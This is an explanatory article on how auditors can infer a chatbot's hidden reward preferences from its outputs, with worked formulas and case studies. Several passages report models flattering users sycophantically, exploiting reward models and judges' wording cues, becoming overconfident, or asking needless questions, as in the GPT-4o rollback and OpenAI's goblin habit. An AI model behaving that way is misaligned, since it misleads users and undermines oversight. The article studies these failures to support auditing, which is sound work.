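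The reward function neither rewarded nor penalised agreement. The sycophancy came from the combination of that function and the training prompts, and a different set of prompts, scored by the same function, produced a model without it. This complicates any attempt to infer a reward function's preferences from a model's behaviour, because an auditor who found the sycophantic model might wrongly conclude that its reward favoured agreement. The model was tiny, however, and one with better arithmetic might have benefited less from the hints.

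Soubki and colleagues could account for the measured change in sycophancy to within 0.033 in every condition. The Price equation is true by definition, which makes this close match less impressive. It divides up a change that has already happened, and they note that it can't forecast a whole training run. Reflection's equation can forecast, but only by assuming a behaviour's advantage stays roughly constant.

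In a related experiment, a feature's correlation with reward at the start of training predicted the direction of its later change better than the size. Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of the internal activity of a 2-billion-parameter model while training it on school mathematics. Features that went with high reward at the start generally became more active, and features that went with low reward became less active, but the size of the change varied from feature to feature. Most of the change happened in the first three to five of 20 updates, although the model's accuracy continued to improve after that.

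Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can find and remove the pressure behind a misaligned trait. Apollo, which evaluates AI models for safety, developed it with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research and tested it across several reinforcement-learning pipelines. The separation matters to an auditor because a change in a trait's frequency is the total effect of these pressures, and several different combinations can produce the same total.

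### What happens when a developer suppresses one bias

Developers usually try to correct a bias they know about, but the correction can create a new habit in the policy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another and partly predict quality. If a developer stops rewarding one of them, the policy may produce more of the others.

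To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against one of Skywork's open reward models, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde r(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They used three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8, each with four random seeds. At λ = 4, the penalty took 4 points off an answer for every additional 100 tokens. Answers became shorter, but the policy also began to express more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions that it had to answer in its own words. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

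In the control run, which had no length penalty (λ = 0), 600 steps of training did not change the policy's confidence or accuracy. This is the experiment's most informative result for anyone inferring a reward model's preferences from outputs, because the reward model probably had a bias that the outputs didn't show. Fein and colleagues had found that Skywork's reward models strongly penalise hedged answers, and the one used here probably does too. Yet with the same reward model, the policy became visibly overconfident only when the developer added a length penalty.

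The experiment shows pressure moving from length to confidence in one small policy trained with one reward model. The evidence for sycophancy is more indirect. Lamparth and colleagues measured how length and sycophancy vary together in the answers of eight language models, because one can substitute for the other only if the two are linked.

They also prove that developers can't tell whether a correction worked by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, which is the usual method. A correction that removed the bias, one that shifted it to another feature and one that went too far can all produce identical scores on such a collection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in answers written by a policy trained on the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that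 none reported enough evidence to show that it worked.

The finished chatbot's answers are the kind of evidence that the developer's benchmark lacks, and outsiders can measure their length, confidence and flattery together. But outsiders don't have a version of the chatbot trained without the correction, so they can't be sure what caused an unusual combination of these traits.

Reflection had a similar problem with Beam's factual questions. An earlier reward had five levels. It scored a confident correct answer higher than a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer higher than a confident wrong one. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, and the policy learned to exploit that. Reflection replaced the five levels with three and told the judge to treat a hedged answer as declining to answer.

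The GPT-4o episode is the best-known case of one reward signal upsetting the balance among others. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had each looked beneficial but had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and probably added to the shift.

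While both versions of the model were available, an outsider could have sent them the same prompts and measured the increase in flattery. But the outputs couldn't have shown whether OpenAI had added a signal that favoured flattery or weakened one that opposed it. OpenAI says it did both. The company didn't see the problem clearly before the release. Its offline tests looked good, and users in its trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release the model measured sycophancy.

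### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's account of the goblins is more detailed, because its researchers could trace the habit from a single reward signal into later models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to examine its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include those words in the review. Use of "goblin" had risen, but the increase didn't look alarming at the time.

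The habit became much more obvious with GPT-5.4. In the Nerdy personality, whose reward turned out to favour creature words, "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

However, a third of the mentions came in answers where no one had selected the Nerdy personality and the Nerdy reward had never applied. OpenAI tracked the rate of creature words through training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Because the rate without the instructions started much lower, the habit could spread well beyond Nerdy and still be concentrated there.

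Beam picked up another habit in the same way, asking needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection had trained it on tasks with a simulated user who held back information, and some of these tasks required follow-up questions. Reflection had to add a grader to its conversational reward to penalise the needless ones. An outsider who noticed them would naturally have suspected the conversational reward, but the habit came from the reward for the simulated-user tasks.

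The habit of mentioning goblins could also spread to later models through SFT examples written by earlier ones. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become a tic, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. An auditor who examined only GPT-5.5 would have found the habit but not the Nerdy personality that explained it.

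Filtering may not always be enough, either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report that some habits persisted when they dropped a set of prompts from the SFT data, but disappeared when a different teacher model answered those prompts.

For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction is stored on the user's computer, and OpenAI published a command that removes it, so outsiders could compare the model with and without the instruction. They can't do this for most chatbots, where a hidden instruction may be concealing a habit that the reward created.

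The table separates the parts of this investigation by what they required.

| Step in the investigation | Could an outsider have done it? |
|---|---|
| Count creature words in old and new models | Yes, with the same prompts sent to both |
| Find that the Nerdy personality used them most | Yes, by selecting each personality in turn |
| Measure Nerdy's share of all responses and mentions | No, this needed ChatGPT's usage records |
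| Find which reward signal favoured the words | No, this needed training answers and their scores |
| Show that Nerdy and other answers changed together during training | No, this needed answers from successive stages of training |
| Find creature words in the SFT data | No, this needed the data |
| Notice that the habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without Nerdy | Yes |

An outsider could have made a good claim about the model's habit and a plausible guess about its cause. The guess would have depended on luck, because users could turn the personality on and off, which they can't do with most reward signals.

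### How faithful a copy is the policy?

In a modern pipeline, the released policy may be several steps away from any reward. Reflection tried three versions of its recipe for training Beam's conversational behaviour. Under the first, the policy's quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Under the second, quality levelled off. The company collected new human ratings every two weeks to recalibrate the reward model. However, it did not train the finished policy directly on that reward. It distilled the policy from two teachers, one for agentic work and one for conversation, and gave it no reward for its own answers during that stage.

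The starting policy also affects the result. Reflection rewrote some of its SFT examples to be more concise and less formulaic. The new starting policy did no better than the old one on the company's conversational test, but it improved much faster with the same reinforcement-learning recipe. If Reflection had stopped both runs after the same number of steps, an outsider would have seen two different policies trained with the same reward.

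A trained model's habits are a poor guide to the relative size of its reward model's preferences. They tend to exaggerate preferences for features that the reference model already produced often, and to understate or omit preferences for rare ones. The trained model can also show habits that merely accompanied high-scoring answers, or that a reward encouraged on other tasks. A striking habit may come from a small reward bonus, and two equally strong habits may come from bonuses of very different sizes, so an auditor can't reliably rank the reward model's preferences by how often each habit appears.

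The distortion is smallest for features that appeared in a sizable fraction of the reference model's answers, because training then included many answers with the feature and many without it. If the reference model used lists in half its answers and the trained policy does the same, while other habits have changed a lot, the combined reward probably had little net preference about lists. Neither model uses triple spaces, but that doesn't show the reward had little preference about them, because training included few if any answers with triple spaces.

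## How can a reward be calculated from a change in outputs?

Training against a reward with a KL penalty should change the odds between two answers by an amount that depends only on the difference in their scores and on the strength of the penalty, β. Measuring the change in odds is therefore enough to recover the scores, apart from an unknown scale and an unknown constant for each prompt. The calculation starts from the formula for the ideal policy.

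### Deriving the formula

Written out in full for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ adds up the numerator over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

To see why no other policy does better, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

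$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Putting this expression for $r$ into the training objective gives, for a single prompt and any policy π,

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

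The equation for $r$ is also the one an auditor needs. Its first term is the implicit reward. Nobody can compute the second, because it requires a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to a given prompt and cancels when the auditor subtracts one answer's reward from another's:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \beta\left[\ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right]$$

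Rewards calculated this way can't be compared between prompts, because each prompt has its own $Z(x)$. For example, we can't tell from the outputs whether the reward model gives higher scores to recipes than to history essays.

The exponential link between reward and behaviour is older than chatbots. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used it to infer the preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. The method assumes that a route's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its reward, and that the reward is a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. It then finds the weights that make the drivers' actual routes most probable. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 72.4% for a model that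 assumed drivers take the fastest route. Routes with equal rewards are equally probable in this model. A chatbot already strongly favours some outputs when its training starts, so the language-model version starts from the reference model's probabilities instead of equal ones.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, made the language-model formula widely known by using it to avoid training a separate reward model. They substituted the expression for $r$ into the Bradley-Terry formula, where $Z(x)$ cancels, and trained the policy directly on human comparisons. In a chatbot trained this way, the first term of the equation is by construction the reward that training fitted. For a chatbot trained against a separate reward model, the equation holds only if training reached the ideal policy.

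Papers differ in how they write β. Here, a larger β means a stronger penalty. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* writes the ideal policy with $e^{\beta r}$, so its β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Beigi and colleagues leave β out of the rearranged formula, so their reward is measured in units of β. With a penalty of 0.1, confusing β with its reciprocal would turn a bonus of 0.18 points into 17.9.

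### An example with bullets and flattery

Suppose an auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model and a trained policy, and finds that 20% of the reference model's answers use bullets, compared with 60% of the policy's. The odds of bullets have risen from 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, a ratio of 6, and the natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.79. If bullets add a fixed bonus to the score and nothing else differs between bulleted and plain answers, the bonus is 1.79β.

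We can illustrate the formula by treating the two styles as the only two possible answers. Bullets became three times as probable and plain text half as probable, so their implicit rewards are β ln 3 = 1.10β and β ln 0.5 = −0.69β. Here $Z$ is 2, and adding β ln 2 to both gives 1.79β and 0. The gap between the rewards is 1.79β with or without this addition, so the auditor could have skipped it.

Flattering openings have risen from 5% to 10%. The odds ratio is 2.1, so the log-odds have risen by 0.75 and the bonus for flattery is 0.75β.

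The auditor probably doesn't know β and can't infer it from the answers, however many there are. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same positive number leaves the ideal policy unchanged. A bullet bonus of 0.18 points at β = 0.1 would therefore produce the same answers as one of 1.79 points at β = 1. But β applies equally to both habits, so it cancels out of the ratio between their bonuses. The bonus for bullets is about 2.4 times the bonus for flattery. Simple counts can't support this kind of claim about strength. Bullets rose by 40 percentage points and flattery by 5, which would suggest a factor of 8.

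The condition that nothing else differs is strong. If bulleted answers also tend to be more complete, the reward calculated for bullets will include part of any bonus for completeness.

Averaging over prompts also distorts the result. Suppose the reference model used bullets in 2% of answers to half the prompts and in 38% of answers to the rest, for an average of 20%. A bonus of 1.79β would raise those rates to about 11% and 79%, for an average of 45%. An auditor who used only the averages would calculate a bonus of 1.18β, about a third too small. Calculating the shift separately for each type of prompt is safer, especially because the Skywork model's bonus for lists was near zero on general questions and large on how-to guides.

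### Estimating the ratio from text alone

An auditor who has token probabilities from both models can apply the formula to any single answer. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log ratio for the whole answer is the sum of the log ratios for the tokens. The log ratio can be large even for text that neither model would ever write. For example, if one model gives a token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log ratio is 6.9. To reduce the influence of such tokens, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* multiplies each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. In a test on a model fine-tuned to favour ten words associated with authority, this weighted score identified the boosted words better than the alternatives did. However, it no longer estimates the reward itself, because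 it depends on how common a word is as well as on how much its probability changed.

With text only, the auditor can't measure the probability of a particular answer at all, because an answer of several hundred words will almost never occur twice. One way around this is to count features, as in the example. The number of answers $n$ needed from each model to detect a change from a rate $p_1$ to a rate $p_2$ is roughly

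$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\; \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the change when it is real (the power).

| Habit | Change in rate | Shift in log-odds | Answers needed from each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted answers | 20% to 60% | 1.79 | about 20 |
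| Flattering openings | 5% to 10% | 0.75 | about 430 |
| A rare habit | 1% to 1.5% | 0.41 | about 7,700 |

These sample sizes are enough to show that a rate has changed, but not to measure the bonus precisely. With 7,700 answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval for the rare habit's shift runs from about 0.12 to 0.70. With 1,000 answers from each model, the interval for flattery runs from about 0.40 to 1.10. Even if the auditor knew the shift for bullets exactly, the bonus for bullets could still be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.5 times the bonus for flattery.

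Counting also requires the auditor to name the feature first, but using a classifier does not. The auditor collects equal numbers of answers from the two models to the same prompts, then trains a network to estimate the probability $c(x,y)$ that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ came from the trained policy.

The log ratio can be read off such a classifier because of the way the two sets of answers mix. Suppose the trained policy writes a certain answer three times as often as the reference model. In a very large mixture, three quarters of the copies of that answer would come from the trained policy. The best possible estimate is therefore 0.75, and the odds of 0.75 to 0.25 give back the ratio of 3. In general,

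$$c(x,y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ln \frac{c(x,y)}{1 - c(x,y)} = \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by β gives the implicit reward. The real sample doesn't need to contain repeated answers, because the network generalises from answers that share features.

If the two samples differ in size, Bayes' rule supplies a correction, which Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, write out for a different problem, that of spotting failures by AI agents. An auditor with twice as many answers from the trained policy would subtract ln 2 from every log ratio. The classifier must also output probabilities. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) points out that a classifier trained only to pick the right label doesn't meet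 the conditions for recovering the ratio. (Beigi and colleagues train a contrastive variant, which picks out the trained policy's answer from a set.)

*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) explains that estimating the ratio directly is easier than estimating each model's probability of giving an answer and then dividing, because the ratio contains less information than the two probabilities. But direct estimation works badly when the two models differ too much. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) found that it usually fails once the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio, exceeds about 20 nats. At that distance, a classifier can label almost every sample correctly and still estimate the ratio poorly. A classifier that is 99.9% sure which model an answer came from gives the same label as one that is 99.9999%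 sure, but the first implies a log ratio of 6.9 and the second 13.8. More data helps only slowly. In a toy problem with a single number to estimate, the estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and the error fell only linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially.

Whether this rules out the method for chatbots depends on which models the auditor compares. Rafailov and colleagues used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to train models to complete film reviews, with KL targets of 3 to 12 nats from the reference model, which is within the workable range. Pretrained models and finished chatbots can be much further apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 texts from each model, and it distinguished the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B from the finished version with 96.8% accuracy. Such high accuracy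 is good evidence that training changed the model, but it also suggests that the estimated ratios may be poor.

Rhodes and colleagues avoided the problem by building a chain of intermediate data sets, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplying those ratios. An auditor could do something similar with checkpoints saved during training, if the developer released them.

### What the calculation needs

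For the calculated bonuses to be those of the developer's reward, the auditor needs the right reference model, a policy trained close to its optimum, and answers that cover the behaviour in question. (Even then, other rewards may fit the same outputs.)

Using the wrong reference model doesn't produce an error message. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* points out that, under mild conditions, any two models define an implicit reward, whether or not one was trained from the other. The paper calculates the reward that would turn Google's Gemma 2 2B into Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, although no developer ever trained on that reward. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the token "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol.

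A more ordinary mistake would be to use the pretrained model as the baseline because the SFT model isn't available. If the pretrained model wrote bullets in 5% of answers, SFT raised that to 20%, and the final policy reached 60%, an auditor who compared the final policy with the pretrained model would calculate a bonus of 3.35β instead of 1.79β. Nearly half of the 3.35β would come from the SFT examples.

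Some recent training methods have no fixed reference model. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a method for training AI agents that penalizes drift from whichever checkpoint wrote the training answers, which may be only a few updates old. The ideal policy for each round has the same exponential form, so the changes compound. If ten rounds each reached their optimum with the same reward, the odds of bullets would grow by a factor of $e^{10b/\beta}$, where $b$ is the bonus. An auditor who compared only the first and last models would overestimate $b/\beta$ tenfold. The estimated ratio between the rewards for bullets and flattery would still be right, because both log-odds shifts grow tenfold.

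Unfinished training can be harmless for the same reason. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) describes an idealised algorithm called natural policy gradient. At every step, it adds a fixed multiple of the reward to the logarithm of each answer's probability, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Even without a KL penalty, the policy has the exponential form at whatever step training stops, and only the scale depends on when that is. But this result assumes exact calculations and a separate adjustable number for every answer, which no language model has.

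Reflection's forecasting equation gives a different answer, because under it common habits shift faster than rare ones. Flattery started at 5%, so it would have needed a large advantage to reach 10% in the time bullets took to go from 20% to 60%. Solving the equation for both habits gives flattery an advantage about 1.4 times that of bullets, which reverses the order.

GRPO departs from the exponential form even if training runs until the policy stops changing. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, trace this to the division by the group's standard deviation and to the penalty, which is meant to estimate the usual KL divergence but in effect pushes the policy like the divergence taken in the opposite direction. Setting the derivative of the objective they analyse to zero gives

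$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = 1 - \frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}$$

where $A$ is the answer's expected advantage. For bullets, the ratio on the left is 1/3 for answers that have them and 2 for answers that don't, a gap of 1.67. For flattery the gap is 0.56. With large groups, the bonus for bullets is then 3 times the bonus for flattery. With groups of two, the advantage depends only on which answer scored higher, so the training signal carries no direct information about the size of the gap. Replacing the penalty with the usual KL divergence and no longer dividing by the standard deviation would restore the exponential form.

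| Description of the training | Bonus for bullets relative to flattery |
|---|---|
| Ideal policy under the KL penalty | 2.4 |
| GRPO run until the policy stops changing, large groups | 3.0 |
| Reflection's equation, stopped part-way | 0.7 |

Every row uses the same four percentages. An auditor who doesn't know how the developer trained the policy can tell that both habits became more common, but can't safely say which bonus was larger. Checkpoints saved during training would help identify the method, because a habit's log-odds change at a steady rate under natural policy gradient with a constant step size, whereas under Reflection's equation the rate depends on how common the habit is.

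*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) also shows that the log ratios don't add up to the exact reward when an agent uses tools whose results it can't predict. When a chatbot writes an answer, its own choice of tokens fully determines the text so far, but an agent's text also includes whatever a web search or a program returns. The policy's choices depend on the expected outcome while the reward depends on the actual one, and the terms for the difference between the two don't cancel.

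Coverage depends partly on the reference model, since training can't reinforce answers that never come up. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models rarely give a token exactly zero probability, but the probability of a whole answer can be extremely small. Coverage also depends on the auditor's sample. A habit that rose from one answer in a million to one in 10,000 would imply a bonus of 4.6β, more than two and a half times the bonus for bullets, but an auditor who collected 7,700 answers from the trained policy would have a 46% chance of never seeing it.

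## Could a different reward model have produced the same outputs?

For any set of outputs, infinitely many reward functions could have led to the same chatbot. Many differ only in ways that hardly matter to an auditor, such as the units of the score. Others favour entirely different features of an answer, and some of these would still fit no matter how many answers the auditor collected.

### Why many rewards fit one behaviour

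Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They supposed that an agent always acts in the best way for its reward and that an observer knows everything it does, and they characterised all the rewards that would make its behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result as a list of inequalities: no alternative action may lead to a higher expected total than the action the agent took. For a chatbot that always gives its highest-scoring answer $y^*$ to a prompt $x$, the list reduces to

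$$r(x, y^*) \ge r(x, y) \quad \text{for every answer } y$$

Suppose the chatbot answers every how-to question with a bulleted list. A reward that adds 10 points for bullets satisfies the inequalities, and so does one that adds 0.01 points. A reward of zero for everything also satisfies them, because every answer then scores the same. Amin and Singh point out that the zero reward remains consistent with any number of observations of this kind.

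Real chatbots are more informative because they give varied answers to the same prompt, and the KL penalty links the frequency of each answer to its score. If the reward were zero for everything, the ideal policy would be the reference model, so any change produced by training against the hidden reward would rule out a zero reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result for comparisons between two behaviours in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If people make mistakes at the rate the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, their choices reveal how far apart the scores are, whereas choices without mistakes reveal only which score is higher. For the same reason, an auditor learns much less from a service that returns only the most probable answer to each prompt.

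### What stays unknown even with an ideal policy

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out which rewards make a given stochastic policy optimal. It studies agents with an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many actions. A KL penalty is equivalent to this bonus plus a fixed extra reward of $\beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the paper's theorem also applies to training with a KL penalty. For single-turn answers, a policy $\pi$ is optimal for a reward if and only if that reward equals the implicit reward, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus some function $v(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

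With 100 prompts and 50 possible answers to each, the reward consists of 5,000 scores. The policy supplies only 4,900 independent numbers, 49 for each prompt, because the probabilities of the answers to a prompt must add up to 1. The missing 100 numbers are the values of $v$. Economists who model choices over time knew an equivalent result much earlier, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits it to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

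The ambiguity is a bigger problem when a model acts over several turns, because reward can then move from one turn to another. For example, one reward might score only the final answer in a conversation. A second might score the answer the same way, but also add 1 point when the assistant asks a clarifying question and subtract it on the next turn, whatever the assistant does there. If later points count as much as earlier ones, both rewards give the same totals and have the same ideal policies, so an auditor can't tell from the outputs whether the developer's reward included the point for questions. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. In a single-turn exchange, no later turn can cancel the point, and potential shaping reduces to adding a constant for each prompt.

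Skalse and colleagues catalogued the changes to a reward that leave different kinds of policy unchanged. The table applies their results to chatbots.

| Change to the reward | Is the ideal policy the same? | Cost to an auditor of single-turn answers |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every answer to a prompt | Yes | Can't compare scores between prompts |
| Multiply every score by a positive number | Yes, if β grows in proportion | Can't express bonuses in points, but can compare them |
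| Move reward between the possible outcomes of one action, keeping the average | Yes | None if the score depends only on the prompt and the answer; matters for agents that use tools |
| Change the scores of answers that never occur | Yes | Can't detect preferences about those answers |
| Any change that keeps the same answers best | Only if the policy always gives a best answer | None when a KL penalty keeps the answers varied |

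*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the main result to problems with infinitely many states and actions, and again finds that the only ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to events of zero probability.

Skalse and colleagues also give a test for whether an ambiguity matters. It doesn't matter if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same answer to the question at hand. For example, they all lead to the same answer about whether bullets earn a bigger bonus than flattery, because constants and units cancel. But they may lead to different answers about whether another chatbot trained on the same reward would start writing triple spaces, because rewards that favour triple spaces and rewards that penalise them fit the data equally well.

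### Separating the reward from the training

These theorems assume that training reached the ideal policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped the equivalent assumption for people, who often fail to get what they want. They describe behaviour as the result of a planner $p$ acting on a reward $R$, where the planner is whatever process turns the reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R) = \pi$. For any behaviour and any reward, there is at least one planner that produces that behaviour from that reward, since a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

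A chatbot's planner is its training process. If bullets rose from 20% of answers to 60%, all of these explanations fit:

- The reward gives bullets a bonus of 1.79β, and training reached the ideal policy.
- The bonus is 3.58β, and training stopped when the log-odds had moved half as far as they should.
- The reward is indifferent to bullets, and the policy learned them from example answers added along the way.
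- The reward penalises bullets by 1.79β, and a programming error made training minimise the reward.

More answers wouldn't help to choose between these explanations, since they all predict the same answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails to identify the true reward. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest program that describes them. Some absurd pairs need hardly more code than the behaviour alone. In one, the planner ignores its reward. In another, the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the agent does and 0 for anything else. A realistic account needs more code because it also has to describe the agent's particular weaknesses. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner minimise it adds almost no code, so the opposite preferences are about as simple as the true ones. The argument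 is partly informal, because the length of a program depends on the language, and they defend it only for languages they consider reasonable.

An auditor of chatbots has an advantage over an observer of people because developers design the training algorithms, often publish them, and watch the reward rise during training. That makes the programming error unlikely. But this knowledge comes from outside the outputs, as Armstrong and Mindermann say it must, and it seldom shows how far training got or what else shaped the policy. Under three realistic accounts of training, all fitted to the same four percentages, the ratio between the bonuses for bullets and flattery was 2.4, 3.0 or 0.7.

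### How much a wrong assumption costs

An auditor has to assume something about the training, and some wrong assumptions are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considered an observer who assumes the exponential link between reward and behaviour when the agent follows some other rule. If the observer wants a reward that ranks all policies correctly, the only harmless mistake is a wrong value for the temperature, which corresponds to β. An observer who only wants to know which actions are best can still infer this if the agent takes the best actions most often.

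Similarly, if training always raised the probability of a chatbot's higher-scoring answers by a larger factor, an auditor who sorts the answers to a prompt by that factor will rank them correctly, even with the wrong formula for converting it into reward. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis, the policy that GRPO settles on meets this condition, so assuming the usual formula would distort the sizes of preferences but not their order. Reflection's forecasting equation, under which common habits shift faster than rare ones, can violate the condition.

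*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a tiny mistake about how heavily an agent discounts later rewards, or about how its actions change its situation, can produce a large error in the inferred reward. On a scale from 0, for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, to 1, the error can be at least 0.5, which means the inferred reward is nearly unrelated to the true one. This is a serious problem for studying agents that take many steps, but it should not affect audits of single-turn answers. The theorem about discounting exempts settings where actions don't affect what comes next, and the theorem about dynamics depends on rewards that vary with what happens after the action.

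A third result does apply to single-turn answers. However small the error in the observed policy, the inferred reward could in some cases have the opposite preferences from the true one. For example, suppose half the reference model's answers open with flattery. A bonus of 0.02β would raise that to 50.5%, and a penalty of 0.02β would lower it to 49.5%. An auditor would need about 39,000 answers from a policy to tell whether it was trained with the bonus or the penalty, and more if the preference were weaker. Skalse and Abate's measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats the two rewards as complete opposites if they depend only on flattery. For most purposes an auditor can report that the preference is too weak to measure, but its sign would matter if another developer trained a model on the same reward with a much smaller β.

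### When one feature hides behind another

The most practical ambiguity comes from features of answers that tend to occur together. It arises even if training was ideal and the auditor knows the formula.

Suppose a reward model rewards only length, and training multiplies the odds of a long answer by 6. The reference model uses bullets in 20% of its answers. Of these, 80% are long, compared with 20% of answers without bullets. Since the reward doesn't depend on bullets, training multiplies the probability of every long answer by 6, bulleted or not, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 100%.

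| Kind of answer | Reference model | Weight after training | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with bullets | 16% | 96 | 36.9% |
| Long, without bullets | 16% | 96 | 36.9% |
| Short, with bullets | 4% | 4 | 1.5% |
| Short, without bullets | 64% | 64 | 24.6% |

Bullets rise from 20% to about 38%, which multiplies their odds by 2.5. An auditor who applied the formula to bullets alone would calculate a bonus of 0.92β, although the true bonus is zero.

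Comparing answers of equal length exposes the mistake. Half of the long answers and 5.9% of the short ones had bullets, both before and after training. The length effect remains when bulleted and plain answers are examined separately, since the odds of a long answer grew by a factor of 6 in both groups. Bullets became more common only because long answers did, much like the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues describe.

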